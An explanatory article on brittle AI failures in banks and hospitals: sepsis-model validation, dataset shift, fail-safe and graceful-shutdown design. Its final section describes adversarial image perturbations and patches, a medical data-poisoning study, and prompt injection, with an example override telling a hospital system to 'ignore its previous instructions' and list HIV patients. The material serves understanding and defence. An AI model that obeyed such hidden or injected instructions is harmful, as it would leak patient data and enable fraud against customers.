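# Brittle AI failures in banks and hospitals, and how such systems can be shut down safely

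## What is brittle failure, and what is a graceful shutdown?

When a lift loses power between floors, springs clamp the brake and hold it there, and the passengers wait unharmed for an engineer. An infusion pump, the bedside device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate, has no equivalent safe position. If it stops while delivering a drug that holds up blood pressure, the patient may be in danger within minutes. A payment system that stops does harm more slowly, as wages fail to arrive and shops decline cards.

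Banks and hospitals now run AI inside services that can't safely be interrupted. These AI systems can suffer *brittle failure*, a sharp loss of correct behaviour after a small or unforeseen change in inputs, data or surroundings. Somebody may then have to stop the system while the service it supports continues. A *graceful shutdown* finishes or freezes the work in progress, hands over whatever is still open and leaves a record from which to restart. It has to be prepared in advance because a brittle failure comes without warning.

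### Where banks and hospitals use AI

In banks, credit models estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and fraud models score a payment for signs of theft while the customer waits. Trading programs place and cancel orders. Service agents, built on the same language models as chatbots, answer customers and sometimes act on their requests.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published the latest British survey figures on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. It is hard to tell how much of the rise is real, because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions both changed between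 the last two surveys, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The results also describe only the firms that took part.

The same survey asked about agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Another 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. At most 9% used agents, or expected to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. DIGIT reports that the most common agents help with office work and programming. A firm whose only agent is a coding assistant therefore counts towards the 80%, as does a firm whose agent writes to customers (16% had such an agent).

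Worldwide figures look lower. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, 81% of which were adopting AI at some level. AI had reached at least the pilot stage in customer support at 74% of the firms, in fraud detection at 57% and in credit risk modelling at 54%. Seers, writing for Reuters, cited the report's fig­ure of 52% of finance firms "already using" agentic AI, but that includes the 29% still running pilots.

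There is no comparable percentage for trading. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms for now mostly confine autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She was referring to the new AI agents, since conventional trading algorithms have for decades placed orders without a person approving each one.

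The most common use of AI in hospitals is the risk alert, in which a model uses electronic health records to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. ASTP (2025), the technology-policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of 2,080 American acute-care hospitals had predictive AI of this general kind in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict how inpatients' health would change. Generative AI, which produces text and can draft clinical notes, came later. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used it in 2024 and a further 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. The "half" in the title combines both groups, so it depends on hospitals carrying out their plans.

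The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives from 120 US health systems, and 75% reported at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). That 59% is lower than the federal figure for 2024, which suggests that the two surveys counted different things and shouldn't be combined into one trend.

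These numbers largely exclude two other uses. Imaging software marks suspicious areas on a scan or moves urgent scans up the queue. Closed-loop devices measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves. For example, a glucose sensor and an algorithm can together control an insulin pump. ASTP asked about models embedded in the health record or launched from it, so its 71% figure does not measure the use of software that runs inside a scanner or a pump.

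### Wrong output, manipulated output, no output

An AI system can give a wrong answer by mistake, give a wrong answer because someone deliberately caused it, or give no answer at all. The distinction matters because an alarm that catches one may miss the others.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives an example of wrong output in which a lender moves into a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time and every availability gauge stays green, but the scores fit the new applicants less and less well. Shelby calls this silent degradation, meaning that the answers get worse while their speed and format stay the same. Because the decline is gradual, the example is not brittle in the strict sense. In an invented example of sudden failure, a hospital laboratory switches its reports of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre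 to micromoles per litre. A healthy patient's result changes from about 1 to about 88, although the patient's health has not changed. If nobody has adjusted the alert model for the new units, it either treats a whole ward of patients with healthy kidneys as having kidney failure, or discards every creatinine value as impossible and keeps running without that data.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that AI tools can produce plausible but clinically inappropriate output, and that hospitals' existing safety reporting may not detect it. Banks have a similar gap. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

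Manipulated output requires an adversary. Suppose a bank's service agent reads documents that customers upload, and a fraudster hides in one of them an instruction to change the phone number on an account. If the agent treats the hidden text as a command, the bank will send the account's security codes to the fraudster. In a hospital, someone with access to a referral letter could plant text that leads a summarising tool to leave out an allergy. Unlike ordinary errors, these failures can be repeated deliberately. A mistake that occurs once in ten thousand normal cases looks tolerable in testing, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time, so the measured error rate is a poor guide to how often it will happen.

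When a model stops producing output, the failure is the easiest kind to understand and, in a bank, usually the easiest to see. If the supplier that hosts a fraud model goes offline, payments pile up waiting for a score. This failure can be harder to notice in a hospital. If the alert model stops because its feed from the health record has broken, nurses see a screen with no alerts, just as they would on a good night. Unless the display shows that the model is running, they take the lack of alerts as a sign that patients are fine.

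A failure in one category can lead to a failure in another. Staff who discover that an agent is following instructions from strangers will probably switch it off, so the manipulation leads to an outage. An attacker may also cause an outage on purpose, to exploit the procedures the bank uses when its model is unavailable.

### Stopping a fraud model

Engineers have terms for what should happen at that point, most of them older than AI. In an invented example that illustrates them all, a bank sends ten transfers a second. Before each one leaves, a model scores it between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of fraud. The bank lets transfers with low scores through and blocks those with very high scores. One transfer in two hundred falls in between, and an analyst looks at it.

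A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped or restricted system causes no unacceptable harm. For the lift, this is standing still with the brake on. Switching off the fraud model isn't enough, because transfers keep arriving and the bank has to handle them somehow. It might hold them all. Few customers would notice a ten-minute hold, but by the next morning people would have missed rent and house purchases would have fallen through. Holding transfers is therefore safe only for a limited time, while the lift can stay stopped more or less indefinitely.

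A *fail-safe* system moves to a safe state when it detects a fault, often by stopping. Holding every unscored transfer is fail-safe as long as the hold is short.

Engineers also call that arrangement *failing closed*, meaning that no payment goes through without a score. If the system *fails open*, every transfer goes through unscreened. The terms come from doors and valves, and have the opposite sense in electrical work, where an open circuit carries no current. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open and the lock on a vault should fail closed, so neither setting is safer in general. The right choice for a fraud model depends on whether a wave of thefts would do more harm to the bank and its customers than a wave of blocked payments. A hospital faces the same choice with software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If the software fails open, it lets every prescription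 through unchecked, and if it fails closed, it delays antibiotics that patients need as well as prescriptions written in error.

Customers tell a bank almost at once when its system fails closed, but the bank may not notice that a system has failed open until the losses come in. A thief who learns that a system fails open also has a reason to knock the model offline. Such a system therefore needs its own loud alarm.

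A *fail-operational* system keeps its essential function going through a fault, because stopping would itself do harm. In this design, the bank runs a second copy of the model in another data centre and switches to it when the first goes down. Breeden raised stronger options for core banking systems, such as completely separate fail-over capabilities or arrangements for one institution to pick up another's basic functions. A second copy protects well against an outage but not against wrong output, since two copies of one model make the same mistakes on the same transfers.

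The bank needs a *fallback* for that, meaning whatever does the work when the AI does not: an older model, fixed rules, another supplier or people. Suppose the fallback is a rule that holds any large transfer to a new recipient, and it catches one transfer in twenty. At ten transfers a second, the analysts would receive 1,800 cases an hour, up from 180 with the AI. If each analyst clears twenty an hour, the bank needs ninety analysts instead of nine. A fallback can look sensible on paper and still fail within the first hour, and a rehearsal that switches off the AI for only five minutes will not reveal the problem.

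*Graceful degradation* means shutting off a system's functions in planned steps, starting with the least essential. The fraud system might first stop writing explanations for analysts. If the database of customers' past behaviour slows down, the system could switch to a smaller model that uses only the details of the transfer, then to the fixed rules, and finally let through only payments to recipients the customer has paid before. Each step reduces accuracy, and staff have to know which step the system is on, or they will trust a crude score too much.

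In a graceful shutdown of the same system, the bank first sends new transfers to the fallback. The model finishes scoring the transfers it has already received, and analysts receive the open cases with their scores. The system then records the model version, the thresholds in use, and the last transfer it handled, so that it doesn't skip or repeat a transfer when it restarts.

A *kill switch* is a blunter tool that stops an automated system immediately from outside it. It leaves work unfinished, which is sometimes the better choice. If a fraudster is steering the model, for example, letting it finish its work means letting it approve the fraudster's transfers. The definition of a graceful shutdown therefore allows for either finishing work or freezing it. An operator who does not yet know which kind of failure has occurred still has to choose between the two.

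*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes "bounded deployment", in which designers limit an AI system's authority and connections from the start, build in ways to undo its actions, and require human approval for some actions. For example, a fraud model that can hold a transfer but cannot close an account leaves less to repair after an abrupt stop.

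### Tight coupling

How much people can improvise when a system fails depends on how tightly its parts are coupled, a property the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a *tightly coupled* system, processes cannot wait, the steps must follow one order, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment and staff. A disturbance in one part reaches the next before anyone has worked out what is going on. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, reorder the work or find a substitute. Perrow concluded that people can often find a remedy during the trouble if the system is loosely coupled, but that designers of tightly coupled systems must build in buffers and substitutes beforehand.

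A single bank can have some AI systems that leave staff time to respond to a failure and others that leave almost none. A mortgage application takes days, so if the credit model is down for an afternoon, an underwriter can start with the property valuation and come back to the score. A fraud model has a fraction of a second to decide on each transfer. If it goes wrong while handling ten transfers a second, it will have decided 6,000 cases by the time somebody notices ten minutes later, which would be quick. Hospitals vary in the same way. A doctor whose note-taking tool fails can type, but a closed-loop insulin pump acts on successive sensor readings, and a false reading can trigger a dose before a nurse has looked at it.

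Automation tends to tighten the coupling, because the person it replaces often provided the slack. When a clerk took two minutes to process a payment, a colleague had time to say that something looked odd. Thapa and colleagues make a related point about infrastructure in general: its operators built their security on the assumption that decisions move at a human pace, and AI systems can act faster than that. Having a person check every decision first would restore the delay, but also the cost that automation was meant to remove. Breeden thinks such checks are unlikely to be realistic for every action an agent takes.

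Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected, however careful the staff, in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody planned. Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few accidents for the risks they run. They explained this partly by noting that even junior crew on a carrier's deck are allowed to halt a landing when they see something wrong. Halting a landing works because the pilot can circle and try again, and the carrier keeps tanker aircraft in the air to refuel planes that run short.

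## Why do models that passed their tests go wrong in use?

Developers usually test a predictive model on cases they held back. They build it on, say, four-fifths of a hospital's past patients, run it on the remaining fifth, and compare its scores with what happened to those people. A good result shows that the model works for similar patients in a hospital with the same machines, record-keeping habits, and definition of the outcome. Any of these conditions can differ where the model is used, or change there later.

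Researchers have documented the problem especially well for a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many American hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and it triggers an alert if the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when a University of Michigan team published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as its first independent validation.

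### The first Epic model

The team compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

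At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of those without it (its specificity). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, a share known as the positive predictive value. That looks surprisingly low next to a specificity of 83%, but it follows from how rare sepsis is:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

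In 10,000 hospital stays where 7% of patients, or 700, have sepsis, the model flags 231 of them. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 9,300 patients without sepsis, or 1,581. Only 231 of its 1,812 alerts, or 12.7%, are therefore correct. (The exact prevalence at Michigan was 6.6%, which lowers the result to the published 12%.) At Michigan, the model alerted on 18% of all patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

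In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to the definition of the outcome rather than to any change in the patients. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

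Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before use. The threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have found any of the patients the model missed. The objection about tuning is harder to dismiss, because results for the first model varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report AUCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier outside evaluations, so in at least one the model did worse than chance.

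### Shortcut learning

A later Michigan study suggested that the model's score depended partly on what doctors had already done. When the researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, the model's accuracy fell to around 53%, HealthITAnalytics reported. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders tests and drugs, these orders enter the record, and the model's score rises. Such a score can look accurate in a test without giving the doctor any new information.

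One cause is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but doesn't reliably indicate it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hip-fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray, and notes that surgeons' ink marks on skin affect the accuracy of software that classifies skin lesions. Testing on cases held back from training rarely exposes a shortcut, because those cases come from the same hospital as the training data. The model can then fail when the hospital buys a new scanner or its surgeons mark fewer lesions.

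The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, seems to depend less on what doctors have already done, though the evidence is mixed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted just the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found no loss when the data were cut off at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they were cut off at the first lactate order.

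### Dataset shift

A model can also fail without relying on a shortcut, when the cases it is used on differ statistically from those it was built on. This is called *dataset shift*, and it can affect the inputs, how often the outcome occurs, or the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

Ordinary maintenance often changes a model's inputs. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a health record system can alter how it defines a variable, so that a model receives a different quantity under the same name. Inputs from scans can also change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses varied across 498 breast X-ray systems in the UK. The auditors did not measure how much these differences affect AI software, but they pointed out that its training images are likely to be older than those a clinic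 now produces.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial of Google's mammography AI in the National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found 54% of cancers, against 44% for the first human reader, with a similar rate of false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it influence care. They had to recalibrate the threshold because the distribution of the data had shifted. If the clinics had used the old threshold from the first day, the error would have affected patients' care.

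The formula above gives the effect of a changed base rate. If a model with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity moves to a hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, then of every 10,000 patients it correctly flags 66 and wrongly flags 1,666. Fewer than 4% of its alerts are correct, although it ranks patients as well as before.

The most damaging change is in the link between input and outcome, because the inputs can look familiar but no longer predict the same outcome. Before 2020, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many of the COVID-19 patients who then arrived had fevers caused by a virus. Nurses at Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital's AI governance committee turned the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient was admitted. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee,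 describe the alerts as spurious and attribute them to dataset shift.

Data from other hospitals support the nurses' complaint but only partly support that diagnosis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

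Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but that explains only part of the rise. The cancellations left a smaller and sicker group of patients, so the share would have risen even if the model was working normally. If the only patients to disappear had been ones who never triggered alerts, though, the share would have been 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day came either from new patients who really were in danger or from false alarms. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their data don't show how many were false. They add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, since hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

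Michigan later turned the original model back on. It was one of the sites in the 2026 validation, all of which used the original model for live alerts until they moved to the new one. Michigan moved in November 2024.

### The updated model

The second version is a different kind of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong and Currey's team tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had all retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. To compare alerts fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

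| Site | Patients with sepsis | Threshold needed | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The improvement is real, but these figures give a hospital little basis for predicting its own results. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more cases than it intended. The base rate alone is not enough to predict how reliable alerts will be, because the formula also depends on specificity. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, but alerts there were more reliable than at Michigan because specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a long and complicated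 stay, which are more common at large specialist hospitals.

Epic also advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour of a stay unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the published accuracy describes only the remaining 70%.

Even the definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9% across three standard definitions, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They saw no decline in performance, but the study lasted less than six months.

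In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues object to the usual way of scoring such models. Most evaluations judge the model once per hospital stay, by its highest score. At the three hospitals they studied, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it, so patients without sepsis had far less time to trigger a false alarm. Measured per stay, the new model had an AUC of 0.86. When the researchers instead judged its predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the version without local retraining, which probably made the result worse. Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions, over a 12-hour window, and obtained AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with retrained models.

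The two teams' results also conflict on how to handle the excess alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a time after the first one, which greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts for patients who went on to develop sepsis. A hospital that adds a silence only after testing the model has therefore not tested the system its nurses will use.

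### When the supplier changes the model

Replacing a model with a new version can cause a failure, even if the new version is better. Both Epic models produce scores from 0 to 100, but the scales don't match. Michigan's threshold for the first model was 6, while Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating the second. A hospital could install the new model and forget to change the threshold. In the data from Tuttle and colleagues, about 14% of stays reached a score of 25 and more than a quarter reached 13, so a threshold of 6 instead of 25 would have at least roughly doubled the number of patients with alerts.

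A bank that sends its data to a model on a supplier's computers may not know which version it is using, whereas the hospitals in the 2026 studies knew and could prepare for the change. Shelby lists an upstream provider's change to the underlying model as one cause of silent degradation. Because the bank's own software has not changed, its engineers have no obvious reason to repeat their tests.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that suppliers regularly update approved mammography software, and cites an earlier study in which the newer of two versions found more cancers than human readers did. A hospital that refused every update would therefore miss real improvements. The software that creates the images also changes. *The impact of updated imaging software* used ultrasound images from before and after such an update to test several models for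 diagnosing breast cancer. Some performed well after the update and others did not, so a hospital can't assume that its own model will.

### A credit model with every light green

Shelby's example of a lender that moves into a new group of customers shows how long a model can degrade unnoticed. The lender's dashboard measures whether the model responds and how quickly, but the problem is in the model's *calibration*, the match between its forecasts and the facts. If a model gives each of a thousand borrowers a 4% chance of default and 40 of them default, it is well calibrated for that group. Engineers call it a *grey failure* when a component is neither working properly nor plainly broken, and Shelby argues that AI normally fails this way.

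This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the delay. A lender makes 1,000 loans a month to people whom its model gives a 4% chance of defaulting within a year. That forecast is right for its traditional customers, who have steady salaries. The lender then starts lending to self-employed people, whose incomes look similar on the application form but vary more from month to month. Of these borrowers, 8% default. The self-employed share of new loans grows by five percentage points a month until it reaches half.

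| Loans made in | Self-employed borrowers | Defaults forecast | Actual defaults | Full result known in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 5% | 40 | 42 | Month 13 |
| Month 5 | 25% | 40 | 50 | Month 17 |
| Month 10 | 50% | 40 | 60 | Month 22 |

Chance alone commonly moves the monthly total by about six in either direction, so the lender can learn nothing from the first result, and the result for month 5 could still be bad luck. Sixty defaults are hard to attribute to chance, but by the end of month 22 the lender has made another 12,000 loans on the same terms. These will bring about 240 more defaults than it forecast. Missed payments would give an earlier but less certain warning, since many people who miss a payment catch up.

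Shelby proposes monitoring the mix of applicants and the calibration of the scores, and deciding in advance how much miscalibration counts as a failure of the service. Monitoring the applicants would have revealed the change in the first few months, but not whether the new customers were riskier, which the lender can only learn from loans it has made. The lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so a model can keep wrongly rejecting good customers without those mistakes showing up as bad loans.

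Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* reports that around 35% of the 32 UK banks that the Bank of England surveyed in August 2020 said COVID-19 had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The Bank explained that models may do poorly in situations absent from their training data, according to Finextra's *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*. British lenders were also granting payment holidays at the time, so a clean repayment record could belong to a borrower who had lost their income, much as a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis.

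This evidence is weaker than the sepsis evidence because the banks were describing their own models, and the headline figure doesn't show how large the errors were or whether customers suffered. Some banks may not have noticed a decline in their models' performance. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, found that the number of applications in use had stayed the same or grown despite these problems. The Bank concluded that firms, many of which had relied on one-off validation, need more continuous monitoring.

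### When treatment changes the outcome

A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, which is faster feedback than a lender gets, but staff act on the model's predictions and can change the outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts HIV infection so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. If the drugs work, the patients stay healthy and the predictions look wrong, so the model's measured accuracy falls as it gets better at prompting useful treatment.

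This can also hide a real decline. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients as likely to have a cardiac arrest. Without help, 30 of them would have one, but staff prevent 20, so the records show ten arrests. A year later the model has deteriorated, and only 12 of the 100 patients it flags would have an arrest without help. Staff have lost faith in the alerts and prevent two of these. The records again show ten arrests, so anyone who judges the model by them will conclude that nothing has changed.

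With sepsis, the distortion can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient's organs are also failing, the case is then recorded as sepsis and the alert as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level after the new model came into use.

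A hospital can avoid both distortions by running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, but only until staff start seeing the scores. After that, the hospital could withhold the scores for randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy in that group. This becomes harder to justify once doctors treat the model as part of normal care, because patients without scores may receive worse treatment. Checking the incoming data instead avoids this ethical problem, but Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, warns that such indirect checks can miss changes that matter to patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run the old and new sepsis models silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients.

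## How can these systems be manipulated into failing?

A model can fail by accident when it is given data from a new scanner or a new group of borrowers. Someone who wants to do harm, or just to get a claim paid, can look for similar changes and make them deliberately. They may alter the input a model scores, corrupt the data it learns from, or hide instructions in material that a language model reads. They often don't need to break into any computers, because banks and hospitals routinely accept data from strangers.

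### Altered inputs

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has designed to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, a 2019 article in *Science* by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, was an early warning about the use of such inputs in healthcare. It pointed out that doctors and hospitals have a motive to use them, because American insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for, and doctors and hospitals earn more when it approves a claim.

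Some billing staff already adjust what they send to that software. In *upcoding*, they enter the code for a more expensive service than the doctor performed. That is fraud, but Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also describe a case that is harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists, advised doctors not to enter the code for metabolic syndrome for patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It recommended entering codes for the conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, so a fraud detector has no false entry to find. A billing team could use an algorithm to search for profitable combinations.

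People manipulate financial models in the same way. In America, borrowers can pay a company to add them as an "authorised user" on a stranger's old credit card, so that the stranger's good record raises their credit score. Money launderers split cash into deposits under $10,000 because American banks must report larger ones. People can use either trick without understanding machine learning, as long as they know roughly what the system measures.

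Attacks on image models are more technical. A typical model takes in about 150,000 numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would push the answer the wrong way, and then move them all slightly in that direction. A person can't see the changes, but their effects add up. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that a model multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds the results. Changing every number by 0.02 in the harmful direction moves the total by

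150,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 3

Such models commonly use a formula to turn a total into a probability, and with that formula, adding 3 to the total raises the estimated chance of cancer from 18% to 82%. Random noise as large as the attacker's changes to the image would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by less than 0.01. A hospital could therefore test its model on thousands of grainy images without discovering the weakness.

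The method also works on real networks, which are more complicated. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma, a skin cancer. The models classified 88% to 95% of unaltered images correctly. When the researchers designed the changes with full access to a model, its accuracy fell to 0%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 100%. They then designed changes using a second model for each disease and tested them on the original models, whose accuracy fell to nearly 0% for eyes, 15% for lungs and 38% for skin. An attacker may therefore not need access to the hospital's own model, although the researchers made this test easier by giving both models for each disease the same architecture.

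One proposed defence is for scanners to store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, so that investigators can later check whether anyone has changed the file. This would expose altered pixels but not a visible patch stuck to the camera lens, because the patch would already be in the image when the scanner fingerprinted it. Finlayson and colleagues designed patches that work on any image, and these reduced accuracy to below 10% even on models other than the one used to design them.

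Developers can also add adversarial examples to the training data. In 2019 the general-purpose defences still materially reduced accuracy, so a hospital that adopted one might have missed more cancers every day to protect itself against an attack that might never happen.

A thief trying to fool a fraud model has less control over its inputs than someone altering an image to fool an image classifier, because he can't change an account's age or past payments. He can change the amount, timing and recipient of a payment, and he finds out each time whether it went through. A bank can slow him down by limiting repeated attempts and not explaining why it blocked a payment. Lenders in the United States can keep less secret, because they must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a dishonest applicant can learn from those reasons what to change.

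### Corrupted training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants false or misleading examples in the data a model learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They used AI to write false medical articles and inserted them into The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments), or 0.001% of the total, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles cost $5 to generate, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content, according to Tangermann in *Poison the AI Well*.

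Tangermann's headline, which describes the "whole thing" as compromised, overstates a 4.8% increase. It is more worrying that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, because a hospital that chose its model by those scores would have had no warning of the poisoning.

The researchers also built a screen that checks a model's output against a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, reports that the screen caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. At that rate, about one harmful answer in twelve would still get through, and the figure doesn't measure how much sound advice the screen would block.

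AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) also describes the attack as simulated. The team put the articles into its own copy of the training data. A real attacker could post them online, but would depend on developers collecting those pages and failing to filter them out.

Banks train fraud models partly on data that criminals supply. For example, a gang could open fifty accounts and spend six months sending small payments between them. Nobody would dispute the payments, so the bank would label them legitimate and retrain its model on them. The gang could then move stolen money in the same pattern. Restarting the model or switching to a second copy wouldn't help. The bank would have to fall back on fixed rules or on a version of the model from before the gang opened its accounts. It could identify that version only if it had recorded what data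 went into each one.

### Hidden instructions

Language models are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone supplies input that the model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* illustrates the direct form with a user who tells a hospital's system to ignore its previous instructions and list every patient with HIV. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, letter or image that the model later processes for someone else.

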